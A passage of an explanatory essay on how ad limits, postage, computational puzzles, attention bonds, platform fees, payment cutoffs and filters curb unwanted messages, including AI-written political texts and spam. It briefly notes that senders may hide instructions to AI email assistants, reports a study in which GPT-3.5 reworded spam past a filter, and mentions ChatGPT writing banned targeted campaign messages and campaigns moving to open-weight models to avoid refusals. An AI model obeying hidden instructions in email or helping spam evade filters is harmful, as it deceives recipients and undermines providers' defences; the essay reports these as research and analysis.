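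The trial never happened because the association settled. It agreed to drop the limits and not to introduce new ones, and Greene approved the settlement in November 1982. Each station could still limit its own advertising, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law. Greene expected competition to encourage restraint, because stations knew that "the public can become sated with commercials". He also noted that there was no evidence that every station had used all the time the code allowed.

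Greene was relying on the inequality's *a*, the viewers a station loses to its rivals when it shows too many commercials. Competition does less to protect against *h*, the loss when people tire of commercials everywhere and turn the television off. It's hard to tell from the 1980s which mattered more, because the Federal Communications Commission, which had its own guideline of 16 minutes of commercials an hour, deregulated commercial television in 1984.

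The campaign group Action for Children's Television asked Greene to keep the limits for children's programmes. He sympathised, but said only Congress could make such an exception. In 1990 Congress set a limit of 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, according to the U.S. Code.

Texting companies that agreed to cap the number of political texts might face a similar lawsuit, since they too would be restricting the supply of a product they sell. An agreement among the campaigns themselves looks less like price-fixing, because they don't sell the texts. A company that sets a cap for its own customers is like the individual station, which remained free to hold back.

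### Charities and parties

In Britain, the pressure for restraint came from a scandal. Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold poppies for a veterans' charity for most of her life, died in May 2015. Newspapers blamed her death on the number of requests she got from charities, although her family said the charities weren't responsible. The industry's self-regulator found that 99 charities had her details and had sent her 466 mailings in one year. That is about nine a week, but an average of fewer than five a year from each charity. Most of the charities could have concluded from their own records that they were being considerate.

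After a review, a new Fundraising Regulator replaced the old body in 2016, funded by a levy on charities that spent at least £100,000 a year on fundraising. Fundraising was still self-regulated, but Parliament gave ministers the power to step in if that failed. The data-protection authority separately fined 13 charities for misusing donors' information, in some cases by swapping it with other charities. Unlike the broadcasters' code, these reforms had state backing. Restrictions on swapping also make donor lists more private, so a charity that annoys its donors bears more of the loss itself.

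The regulator's effect on the volume of mail is hard to measure because stricter European data-protection rules followed in 2018. Some charities also changed their practices voluntarily. From 2017 the Royal National Lifeboat Institution, which runs Britain's lifeboats, contacted only people who had said they wanted to hear from it. It expected this to cost about £36 million over five years. A small charity that depends on letters to strangers might not survive a similar decision.

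Political parties' pledges about AI have mostly concerned the content of messages. Before the 2024 European elections, Europe's political parties signed a voluntary code, promising not to spread deceptive AI-generated material and to label what they made with AI. Later that year the research group AI Forensics found 51 AI-generated images in French parties' campaigns, none of them labelled.

A party can more easily pledge not to use fakes than to send fewer messages, because giving up fakes also spares it the embarrassment of being caught with one. A party that promises to send half as many texts gives up something its supporters may think it needs to win. Its rivals would also have trouble checking that it kept the promise, because texts go to private phones, so campaigns would have to open their delivery records to an auditor. PACs that hadn't signed the pledge could still send more texts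 to make up the difference.

### What AI developers refuse to write

AI developers bear hardly any of the shared loss, because a voter who stops reading political texts doesn't stop paying for a chatbot. But they would also lose little revenue by refusing to write the texts. In the earlier example of a campaign that sends each of a million voters a different message, the developer gets about $1,000 and the companies that deliver the texts get $30,000. A single scandal about AI and elections could easily cost a developer more than many such campaigns would bring in.

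AI developers set different limits on persuasive messages. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for political campaigning, lobbying or spam. Anthropic used to forbid campaign and lobbying content in general, but in 2025 it replaced that ban with narrower ones on deceiving people, disrupting elections and targeting voters. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids spam and misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning. A campaign that wants help with an honest speech could therefore use some of these services but not others.

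Apart from the bans on spam, these rules mostly concern a message's purpose or honesty rather than how many messages are sent. Volume is hard for a model to judge because a request for one fundraising email looks the same whether it is the only one or the first of a million. The developer can see how much text an account produces, but high volume doesn't show that messages are unwanted, since shops and banks also send millions of slightly different messages to customers who want them. To check whether the recipients had agreed to be contacted, the developer would need the sender's mailing list.

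OpenAI's early attempts at enforcement had mixed results. In August 2023, Washington Post reporters found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, even though OpenAI's rules already banned them. In January 2024, after the Post reported on a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI suspended Delphi, the company that had used its technology to build the bot for a group supporting him. Such a chatbot is easy to find because it talks to the public under a candidate's name, but a fundraising email doesn't show which model wrote it.

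Models still produce political arguments when instructed to, as they did against the champion debaters, and Convos already supplies chatbots to dozens of campaigns. Campaigns can therefore use AI to persuade voters even if individual developers forbid it.

Open-weight models make refusal easier to get around because anyone can download and run them on their own computers. Their licences may forbid spam, as Meta's Llama licence does, but the developer can't monitor downloaded copies or switch them off. When the Post asked about OpenAI's rules, the group behind the Phillips chatbot said it had asked Delphi to use open-source technology instead.

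How much a developer's refusal matters depends on what the sender pays for delivery. If a campaign can't use its preferred model and has to pay twice as much for another, the total cost of a million tailored texts rises from $31,000 to $32,000, or 3%. For a million tailored emails, which cost only $100 to deliver, the total rises from $1,100 to $2,100. So refusal by one developer could discourage some tailored email, but it would hardly affect texting. If everybody gets the same wording, a refusal makes almost no difference to either.

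Refusal could matter more for long conversations with voters, where some models are more persuasive than others. But much of AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it wrote, and a weaker model can write a lot too.

If all the leading developers refused together, campaigns would have fewer alternatives, though they could still use open-weight models. An agreement among competitors not to sell to a class of customers could raise antitrust questions, as the broadcasters' code did, while a developer acting alone faces less antitrust risk.

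If an AI's refusal to write persuasive messages did work, it would hurt small senders most, because they have fewer messages over which to spread the cost of a human writer.

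## Charging for messages

A charge limits messages even if senders don't promise restraint, because a sender drops every message that earns less than it now costs to send. The sender pays in all the schemes below, but the schemes differ in who gets the money and what paying reveals.

| Charge | Who gets the money | What paying reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat postage | The channel's owner or a government | The message is worth at least the price to its sender | It also stops messages that people want |
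| Computational puzzle | Nobody | The sender had computing time to spare | Spammers can steal computing time |
| Attention bond | The receiver, if she keeps it | The sender expects a welcome, or can afford to lose the money | Small payments between strangers are costly and invite fraud |
| Platform charge | Mostly the platform | The message is worth at least the price to its sender | The platform sets the price to suit itself |
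| Submission fee | The institution that reads the submission | The author thinks the chance of success is worth the fee | It keeps out people with little money |

### Postage

Even a one-cent charge per email would put pharmacy spammers out of business. The Storm botnet made one sale for every 12.4 million addresses, so it would have paid $124,000 per sale. A shop that makes $50 on each sale and spends nothing on writing would need 202 sales per million emails to break even, up from 2. If texts carried the same charge, it would need 800 sales per million texts, up from 600.

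However, everyone else would pay too. According to *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004), one cent per email would have come to $91 billion a year in 2004, which corresponds to the paper's estimate of 25 billion legitimate emails a day and so excludes spam. Van Zandt found that a tax on messages can benefit every sender who gets the revenue back. But a flat charge would still discourage a short note to a colleague as much as an advertisement.

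Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005), in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, tested email postage in two laboratory experiments. Yale Daily News reported that groups of players solved an electronic crossword, earned money for speed and correct answers, and could email one another for help. Some paid a flat rate for email and others a small amount per message. Those who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer people and read a larger share of the messages they received.

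They also earned less from the game, and Sunder thought the price of email might be the reason. Players were mostly asking for help or giving it, so there was little junk for the charge to remove. The experiments therefore show that postage makes people more selective, but not that it would improve an inbox full of spam.

Recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was important. If recipients ignore postage, it can reduce the number of messages but can't help them choose among the rest.

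Ascher (2008), in *synthetic economy to tackle email overload*, describes a company trial with a different result. Office workers could attach a virtual currency to their emails, and the amount affected how quickly colleagues opened them. The currency seems to have gone to the receiver, which would give her a reason to notice it. But senders chose the amounts, so they may have attached more to messages that already looked urgent.

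### Puzzles instead of money

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making senders spend computing time on each message. Before sending it, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. In one version, the computer must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime number. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. With a prime about 300 digits long, finding an answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes only one.

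The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for many messages. Dwork and Naor still wanted to allow some bulk mail, so an authority would keep a secret shortcut to the puzzles and let bulk senders use it for a fee, which could go to the recipients. People could also exempt their friends and any mailing lists they had joined.

Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, needs no central authority. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of ones and zeros (Back, *Hashcash*, 2002). The sender's computer takes the recipient's address and the date, adds a random number, and applies the function. It keeps trying new numbers until the result starts with enough zeros. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts on average, and each further zero doubles the work.

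Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard such puzzles would have to be. Suppose it costs a spammer $1 a day to run a computer, the spammer wants to earn another $1 from it, and advertisers pay a tenth of a cent per message. The computer then has to send 2,000 messages a day, and a puzzle that takes 43 seconds per message would limit it to that number. The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so ordinary users would seem to be well under the limit.

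But spammers can hijack computers instead of buying them. If they controlled a million, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes. Laurie and Clayton compared this limit with the email that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday, and found that about 1.6% of them exceeded it. The puzzles would also have delayed 13% of customers during a busy hour, because many people switch on their computer, write several emails and switch it off again.

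Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea of having senders solve puzzles unusable, according to CircleID. Horsfall (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, quotes Clayton as saying that puzzles would only ever "freeze out low profit-margin spam". Because few people used Hashcash, Adam Back had avoided requiring it and treated a solved puzzle as a reason not to class a message as spam.

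A campaign could pay for computers instead of hijacking them. At $1 a day per computer, solving a six-minute puzzle costs 0.4 cents, much less than the three cents the campaign pays to deliver a text.

### How a bond can beat a tax and a filter

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) compares attention bonds with a flat tax and a hypothetical perfect filter. After reading a message, the receiver can keep the bond or return it.

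In their model, a message is worth *s* to the sender and *r* to the receiver if she reads it. Sending costs the sender *c*ₛ and reading costs the receiver *c*ᵣ. The sender knows *s* in advance, but the receiver has to read the message to discover *r*. There are four kinds of message:

| | Sender gains (*s* > *c*ₛ) | Sender loses (*s* < *c*ₛ) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver gains (*r* > *c*ᵣ) | Sent and wanted, such as news from a lost friend | Wanted but not sent, such as free expert advice |
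| Receiver loses (*r* < *c*ᵣ) | Sent but unwanted, such as propaganda, polls and scams | Neither sent nor wanted, such as an embarrassing confession |

A message benefits the sender and receiver overall whenever *s* + *r* is greater than *c*ₛ + *c*ᵣ. This includes some messages the receiver would rather not get, because the sender gains more than the receiver loses.

Suppose sending a message is free and reading it takes 10 cents' worth of the receiver's time. A student wants to ask the receiver a question about her work. The message is worth 50 cents to the student and 4 cents to the receiver, so the receiver loses 6 cents by reading it, but together they gain 44 cents.

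A perfect filter blocks the message because the recipient doesn't want it, so the net gain of 44 cents is lost. With a tax of 8 cents, the student still writes, but the recipient loses 6 cents unless the tax goes to her. With a bond of 8 cents that the recipient keeps, the student gains 42 cents and the recipient gains 2. The bond works better than the filter because it lets the student pay the recipient to read a message she would otherwise refuse.

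For this message alone, a tax paid to the receiver would work as well as the bond. The two differ when she hears from several kinds of sender. Suppose a stranger has found her library card, and telling her is worth 5 cents to him and 60 cents to her. A spammer also has an advertisement for pills, worth 1 cent to him and nothing to her. The table shows the joint gain in cents, including any tax, since somebody receives it.

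| | Student's question | Found library card | Pill advertisement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 44 | 55 | −9 | 90 |
| Perfect filter | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Tax of 8 cents | 44 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Bond of 8 cents | 44 | 55 | 0 | 99 |

The bond does best only if the stranger trusts her to return his eight cents. If she kept every bond, he wouldn't write, and the bond would do no better than the tax. Loder and colleagues suggest that she might return it for several reasons, such as to show the sender that she wants to hear more and to build a reputation that encourages other people with useful messages to write. Bonds can also run the other way, with the receiver offering to pay for messages that nobody would otherwise send her.

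### When receivers ask for too much

A receiver who sets her own price may set it too high. Suppose she can't tell senders apart and keeps every bond. Each message is worth anything from 0 to 20 cents to its sender and, independently, anything from 0 to 20 cents to her, with all values equally likely. Sending is free, but reading costs her 16 cents, so the average message leaves her 6 cents worse off. By the formulas in the paper, the average results in cents, for each message that somebody might send, are:

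| | Receiver | Senders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | −6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Perfect filter | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Charge of 6 cents, paid to her | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Bond of 13 cents, her own choice | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The recipient does best with a bond of 13 cents, but that bond stops 65% of the messages and makes the combined benefit to her and the senders lower than it would be with no charge. A government charge of six cents would produce a higher combined benefit. But the government would have to know how much harm the average message does her, and charge the same for messages to people who mind less.

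Receivers can also lie about their interests. When people with different interests ask for different bonds, senders can use the amount to guess who wants to hear from them. Suppose gardeners ask for 50 cents, and a florist makes $1 whenever a gardener reads its message. A driver with no interest in flowers can also ask for 50 cents and collect the florist's money. The florist breaks even with one such driver for every gardener. If there are more, it loses money and stops writing to both groups. Loder and colleagues point out that a driver who lies may no longer hear from garages.

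If forfeited bonds went to charity, receivers would no longer be tempted to lie, but they would get nothing for their time. *Revisiting stamps for email* (Seth's Blog, 2023) describes apps that require strangers to donate an amount the receiver chooses before their email reaches the receiver's inbox. One problem is that it feels awkward to accept the donation and then ignore the email.

The email specialist John Levine raised more practical objections in *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008). Scammers could trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds, or back their own messages with fake banks. Levine estimated that if one email in a hundred carried a bond, there would be about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal then handled, which was about 500,000 a day. He added that a system able to prove who sent each message could fight spam more directly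 by tracking senders' reputations.

Bonds also suit advertising better than persuasion. A florist gains nothing from people who don't want flowers, so it has a reason to leave them alone. Loder and colleagues note that political senders may value being heard even when the receiver gets nothing from the message. They also count the sender's gain as a gain to society, which makes little sense when one campaign wins a vote at another's expense. And a bond does little against successful manipulation, because the receiver judges the message after reading it, and someone who has just fallen for a fake investment will probably return the scammer's deposit.

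### What platforms charge

A platform can avoid most of Levine's objections, because it controls the accounts at both ends and already handles payments. LinkedIn sells subscriptions that include monthly credits for messaging strangers, and it returns the credit for any message that gets a response within 90 days. This resembles an attention bond, except that LinkedIn keeps the money and returns the credit even if the response is a refusal. The messaging app Telegram comes closer to the original bond. Since March 2025, it has let paying subscribers charge strangers for each message and keep most of the money.

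Meta charges businesses for marketing messages on WhatsApp. In 2025 it charged about one cent for a message to someone in India and more than ten cents for one to someone in Germany. Meta apparently didn't trust the price alone to keep the volume down. It also limits how many of these messages a person can receive, and in April 2025 it stopped delivering them to American numbers.

A platform that wants revenue has no particular reason to choose the price that is best for receivers. In the last example, it would make the most money by charging 10 cents, because the messages are worth up to 20 cents to senders. It would charge the same price whether the average message cost the receiver 6 cents or 15. It has a reason to consider the receiver's cost only because annoyed users might leave.

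### Submission fees

A flat fee for submitting work can discourage weak submissions more than strong ones. In the conference simulation described earlier, a paper in the bottom half by quality had a 5% chance of acceptance. If submitting costs $100, each acceptance costs an average of $2,000 for such papers, compared with $200 for papers with a 50% chance. Postage lacks this advantage because a spammer's profit doesn't depend on an expert's approval.

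IJCAI-ECAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, introduced a fee of $100 per submitted paper for 2026. It exempted any paper whose authors had no other submission, and said the proceeds would support its reviewers. A student with a single paper therefore pays nothing, unless a co-author has submitted another one. At six hours of reviewing per paper, $100 comes to about $17 an hour, which is little for an expert but more than reviewers usually get.

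British employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims against their employers, show how strongly fees can reduce volume. In 2013 the government introduced charges of up to £1,200 per claim, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. The success rate also fell, as the UK Supreme Court noted when it struck down the fees in 2017, which suggests that the fees didn't mainly discourage weak claims. Many claims were for small sums such as unpaid wages, so even a worker with a good case could lose money by bringing it. The fees therefore favored claims for large sums, which weren't necessarily the strongest.

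### Cutting off the payments

Reducing a sender's profit per response raises the break-even response rate, just as a charge on each message does. If half of a spammer's orders fail at the checkout, the spammer needs twice as many responses to break even. People who send honest messages pay nothing extra.

Merchants who advertise through spam need a bank that will accept card payments for them, and few banks will. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the products that spammers advertised, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). A merchant can replace a blocked website within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A merchant who loses an account may also lose the withheld money, which can exceed $1 million.

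*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied what happened when brand owners attacked these accounts. The brand owners bought goods to find out which bank took the payment, then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. Over two years, the researchers placed their own orders with 40 sales networks that paid commissions to spammers and other advertisers.

When a network stopped using an account after a complaint, its next sale went through a new bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% for accounts without complaints. The researchers could buy nothing more in 21% of the cases with complaints, only slightly more than the 18% in cases without them. An isolated complaint therefore seems to have raised a network's costs without usually shutting it down.

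Persistent complaints did much more. One software company complained about every network that sold counterfeit software and about each new account the networks opened. In late 2011 the networks began to close, and participants in underground forums soon reported that all of them had. Pharmacy networks were harder to stop. Some telephoned new customers before charging them, which made test purchases more difficult. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes specialist firms that enabled counterfeit shops to keep taking card payments.

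This approach doesn't work against a campaign that only wants votes or a state that spreads propaganda, because neither takes money from the people it writes to. Political fundraisers do take money from them, so ActBlue can cut off a PAC's donations in much the same way.

### Who would pay and send anyway

Senders can use hijacked machines to get around puzzles, but these machines are less useful for avoiding monetary charges because the owner of a hijacked account eventually sees the bill. An ordinary campaign has no use for hijacked machines, but a state that wants to hide its involvement might steal accounts. It may also worry more about leaving a record of its payments than about the price.

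A rich persuader could easily afford the price itself. Robokiller's data suggest there were 15 billion political texts in 2022. A charge of one cent on each would have totaled $150 million, about 1.4% of what campaigns spent on advertising in the 2024 cycle. A foreign government could send 100 million messages at that price for $1 million.

Fundraisers are more sensitive to price, because their messages have to bring in at least as much as they cost. If postage added a cent to the cost of each text, a PAC that sends a million would need 2,667 gifts of $15 rather than 2,000 to recover its costs, so it would have a reason to drop any appeal that brings in fewer. A campaign that wants votes doesn't need its messages to raise money, and can keep sending them as long as donors fund it.

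Receivers could set a price high enough to matter even to a state. If everyone demanded a $1 bond and kept it, the 100 million messages would cost $100 million. Using the earlier, generous estimate of one changed mind per 500 texts, a campaign would pay an extra $500 for each mind it changed.

Charges do the most harm to senders with little money. Levine pointed out that a two-dollar bond would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. Charges would also affect election campaigns unequally, because some have less money than others and some rely more on email. With one-cent postage, a candidate who emails 100,000 supporters every week would pay $1,010 per mailing instead of $10, while a rival who relies on television would pay nothing extra.

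A free allowance would help the smallest senders. Seth's Blog suggests requiring stamps only from people who send more than 50 emails a day. But a sender with 20,000 fake accounts could send a million free emails a day, so the allowance would need some identity check.

Getting everyone to adopt a charge at once is hardest for email, because nobody owns it. If only one person demands a bond, most strangers will not write to her, and she may miss messages she would have wanted. This problem is smaller for texts and social platforms, where a few phone carriers or a single company can start charging every sender on the same day. But Loder and colleagues warn that a charge on one kind of traffic can push messages into another. If only texts became more expensive, campaigns would probably send more email.

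## Filters and opt-out lists

Most people who use email already rely on a filter, because their provider sorts the mail before they see it. People can also refuse messages by joining an opt-out list, but the list works only if senders obey it.

### The layers of an email filter

Gmail starts by checking who sent a message. Under a system called SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a charity's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. The owner can also use DKIM, which signs each message with a code that nobody else can produce. DMARC then checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the sender's address that the reader sees. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from every sender, and all three from bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who has ever sent close to 5,000 messages in a day to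 personal Gmail accounts. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks these rules.

A spammer can buy a new domain for a few dollars and sign every email correctly, so authentication doesn't show that a message is welcome. But authentication lets Gmail keep a record of each sender. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that Google rates the reputation of senders' domains and servers, and that senders can look up their own ratings. A new domain has no record, so Google wants bulk senders to increase their volume gradually.

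Spam complaints also affect delivery. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that people report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. DanChurchAid, the Danish charity, had 0.49% of one group of recipients unsubscribe after a single email in 2015. If a quarter of them had reported it as spam instead, the complaint rate for that group would have been above 0.1%. Google also requires marketing emails to have a one-click unsubscribe option, which gives annoyed readers an alternative to complaining.

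A complaint limit works a bit like a fee charged only for unwelcome messages. It makes senders bear more of the harm they cause, which encourages restraint even in a crowded channel. But opponents can abuse it. If a campaign emails 100,000 Gmail users, 300 hostile subscribers can push it to the 0.3% limit by reporting the email as spam.

Filters also examine the text. A Bayesian filter, the classic kind, compares how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. Suppose nine emails in ten are spam, so the odds that an email is spam are 9 to 1 before the filter reads it. If "refund" is 16 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, an email that contains it has odds of 144 to 1. If the email also contains a word that is 20 times as common in wanted mail as in spam, the odds fall to about 7 to 1. A spammer can therefore get past this filter by using more words that are common in wanted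 mail.

Email that passes all these checks may still be delivered to a "Promotions" tab or placed far down the list. If few people scroll down to a message, it has little more effect than a blocked one.

An AI assistant can now do some of the reading as well. In January 2026, Google took its first steps towards an AI product that can handle a person's inbox, according to Fortune's *Gmail* page. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens in 2025 for text that its mid-range models read. At that price, an assistant can read a 300-word email for about an eighth of a cent, while five seconds of a person's time costs over 20 times as much. Such an assistant is the kind of machine Herbert Simon had in mind, one that takes in more information than it puts out.

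Even so, providers have a good reason to run the simple checks first. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Reading them all at that price would cost about $17 million a day.

Assistants could also change what senders do. An assistant doesn't get annoyed and leave the channel the way a person might, so senders have one less reason to hold back. They may also start writing for the assistant instead of the reader, for instance by hiding instructions to it in an email.

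### When nine messages in ten are unwanted

Every filter lets some spam through and loses some wanted mail, and a change that reduces one error usually increases the other. Suppose a person gets 1,000 emails, of which 900 are unwanted. (Anderson and de Palma cite lower estimates from the 2000s, of 55% to 80%.) As before, each unwanted email that reaches her takes five seconds of her time, worth just under three cents. The last two columns show her total loss if each wanted email she misses costs her $1 or $10.

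| Filter | Spam let through | Wanted emails lost | Loss at $1 each | Loss at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Lenient: catches 90% of spam, loses 0.1% of wanted mail | 90 | 0.1 | $2.60 | $3.50 |
| Medium: catches 99%, loses 1% | 9 | 1 | $1.25 | $10.25 |
| Strict: catches 99.9%, loses 5% | 0.9 | 5 | $5.03 | $50.03 |

The medium filter is best for someone who loses $1 for each email they miss, and the lenient one for someone who loses $10. The second person would be better off with no filter than with the strict one. A freelancer waiting for job offers and a retired person who mostly gets newsletters may therefore need different settings.

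She could search her spam folder for the missing emails, but with the medium filter, the folder would hold 891 unwanted messages and one she wanted. Looking through them all would take over an hour and undo most of the benefit of filtering.

A stricter filter also becomes more worthwhile as spam increases, even though it blocks more wanted mail. In the table, switching from the lenient filter to the medium one is worthwhile if a lost email costs less than $2.50. If spam grows elevenfold, to 9,900 messages for every 100 wanted ones, that threshold rises to $27.50. Switching makes honest senders lose ten times as many messages, although they haven't changed anything. Even with the medium filter, half of what reaches the inbox is still spam.

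Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If Gmail blocks 10 million spam emails a minute and has two billion users, the remaining 0.1% would be about 14 million emails a day, or less than one a month per user. Many people would find that hard to believe. The true share that gets through is probably higher, because Google can count only the spam that its filter or its users identify. Google's page also doesn't say how much wanted mail Gmail wrongly filters out.

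### Why filtering can increase sending

A sender whose messages often get blocked may give up, or may send more of them. Suppose reaching a person is worth $1 to the sender, each message costs two cents, and a second copy adds nothing once one has arrived. If each message has the same independent chance of getting past the filter, the most profitable number to send is:

| Share the filter lets through | Messages sent | Average number reaching her inbox | Chance that at least one arrives |
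|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 16 | 1.6 | 81% |
| 3% | 14 | 0.42 | 35% |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A filter that lets through 3% of messages more than halves the number that reach the recipient, even though the sender sends 14 times as many as without a filter. With a filter that lets through 10%, the recipient gets more messages than with no filter. The sender stops only with the strictest filter, because each message then costs two cents and earns one on average. If messages cost almost nothing to send, as spam does, the filter has to be far stricter before the sender stops.

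The important assumption here is that each message has an independent chance of getting past the filter. This is roughly true if the filter checks only the text and the sender words every message differently. It is false if the filter keeps track of senders, because once it has blocked the first few messages from a sender, it will probably block the rest. AI makes it cheap to write many versions of a message, which helps senders much more against the first kind of filter.

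An experiment with old spam weakly supports this. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword emails that SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, had caught. The filter let through 9.4% of the reworded emails when they kept most of their original headers (the technical information attached to a message), and 73.7% when most headers were removed. Replacing individual suspicious words with milder ones, without AI, got at most 0.4% through.

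The 73.7% comes from just 137 emails. With the headers removed, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam even before any rewording, so few emails were left to test. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis replaced the senders' addresses with dummy ones, so they didn't test reputation directly. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that rewording helps spammers much less when a filter can check more than the text.

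Evidence from real spam is similar. The study that found AI behind 51% of spam used emails that Barracuda's systems had already caught. AI wording didn't get those messages past the filters, but the study can't show how many others got through. Its lead author told Columbia Engineering that better wording makes spam harder to detect. But *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, a co-author of the study, thinks AI-generated spam isn't something to worry about as long as it remains text.

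Filters can use AI too. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from late 2024, credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam. If Gmail was already stopping 99.9% of spam, it could not have blocked 20% more of the same mail, so the figure must refer to a narrower measure or reflect an increase in spam sent. Google also reported that users found 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier, which is better evidence of improvement, though the number of scams sent may also have changed.

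The text of a message doesn't always show whether the recipient wants it. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had two language models sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 33 phishing emails as valid, but it recognised just 29% of the spam, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 recognised 25%. Both passed most of the remaining spam as valid. When the researchers added the sender's address, links and attachment names, the models missed even less phishing, but spam recognition fell to 25% for Gemini and 19% for Qwen.

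AI had invented much of that extra information, and most of the emails were AI variations on older ones, so a filter with real sending records should do better. The models also had no information about the recipients. The same shoe sale email is spam to most people but welcome to someone who signed up for it. A personal assistant with a record of what its user reads could therefore have an advantage.

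### AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, filters music by whether AI made it rather than by who sent it. Since January 2025, it has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks, which it leaves out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It has also labelled them since June 2025. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that by October 2026 nearly 90,000 such tracks were arriving every day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

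Uploads grew quickly despite the exclusion. The table combines figures from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*, Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

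| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

AI uploads to Deezer more than quadrupled while the number of other tracks stayed roughly level, so AI music has added to human music there, with no sign yet of replacing it. Deezer's decision to stop recommending AI music probably had little effect on uploads. Musicians usually send a track to many streaming services at once through a distributor, so exclusion by one small service barely changes what they can expect to earn.

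(The figures are approximate. Deezer counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and over 42 million by August 2026, which works out at nearly 120,000 a day in 2026. It may have been checking older tracks too.)

Deezer says that AI music gets few streams because it is excluded from recommendations and editorial playlists, but it offers no comparison with a service that recommends such music. Suppose that recommendations and editorial playlists account for a third of listening, which is a guess, and AI tracks get 2% of all streams. Their share of the other two-thirds would then be 3%. If they did equally well in recommendations and playlists, their overall share would rise from 2% to 3%, still far below their share of uploads, which is half. The true effect could be larger, because people search for songs they first heard through a recommendation.

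Much of the gap has other causes. New uploads compete for streams with the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs, and most new tracks by unknown human musicians get few listeners too. Many AI tracks were also never meant for listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across the catalogue. If that share still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up less than half a percent of all streams.

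People seem to avoid AI music for reasons other than how it sounds. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people, 97% failed to tell two AI songs and one human one apart. If passing meant judging all three correctly, they did worse than chance, since guessing would have succeeded one time in eight. But 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music, and Deezer plans to let them remove it from search results by the end of 2026. A good test of the filter would be to lift it for a random group of users and see what they play.

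Deezer says its detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 of each arriving a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. The software looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that AI music generators leave in the sound. A 50-word text message has much less room for such traces, and a human may have edited it.

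Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't solve the problem with persuasive messages, because a voter might welcome an AI-written reminder of where to vote and hate a fundraising appeal that a human wrote. Persuaders also send messages to people who didn't ask for them, whereas a song takes up nobody's time unless someone plays it. Unlike a song, which needs many plays to earn much, a scam needs only one victim, so a filter that leaves scammers with 1% of people's attention may still leave them enough.

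Deezer pays the royalties, so unlike an email provider, it can stop a scammer's income by withholding payment, and it doesn't pay for fake plays. In July 2026 it also announced that it would remove AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months.

### Who controls the filter

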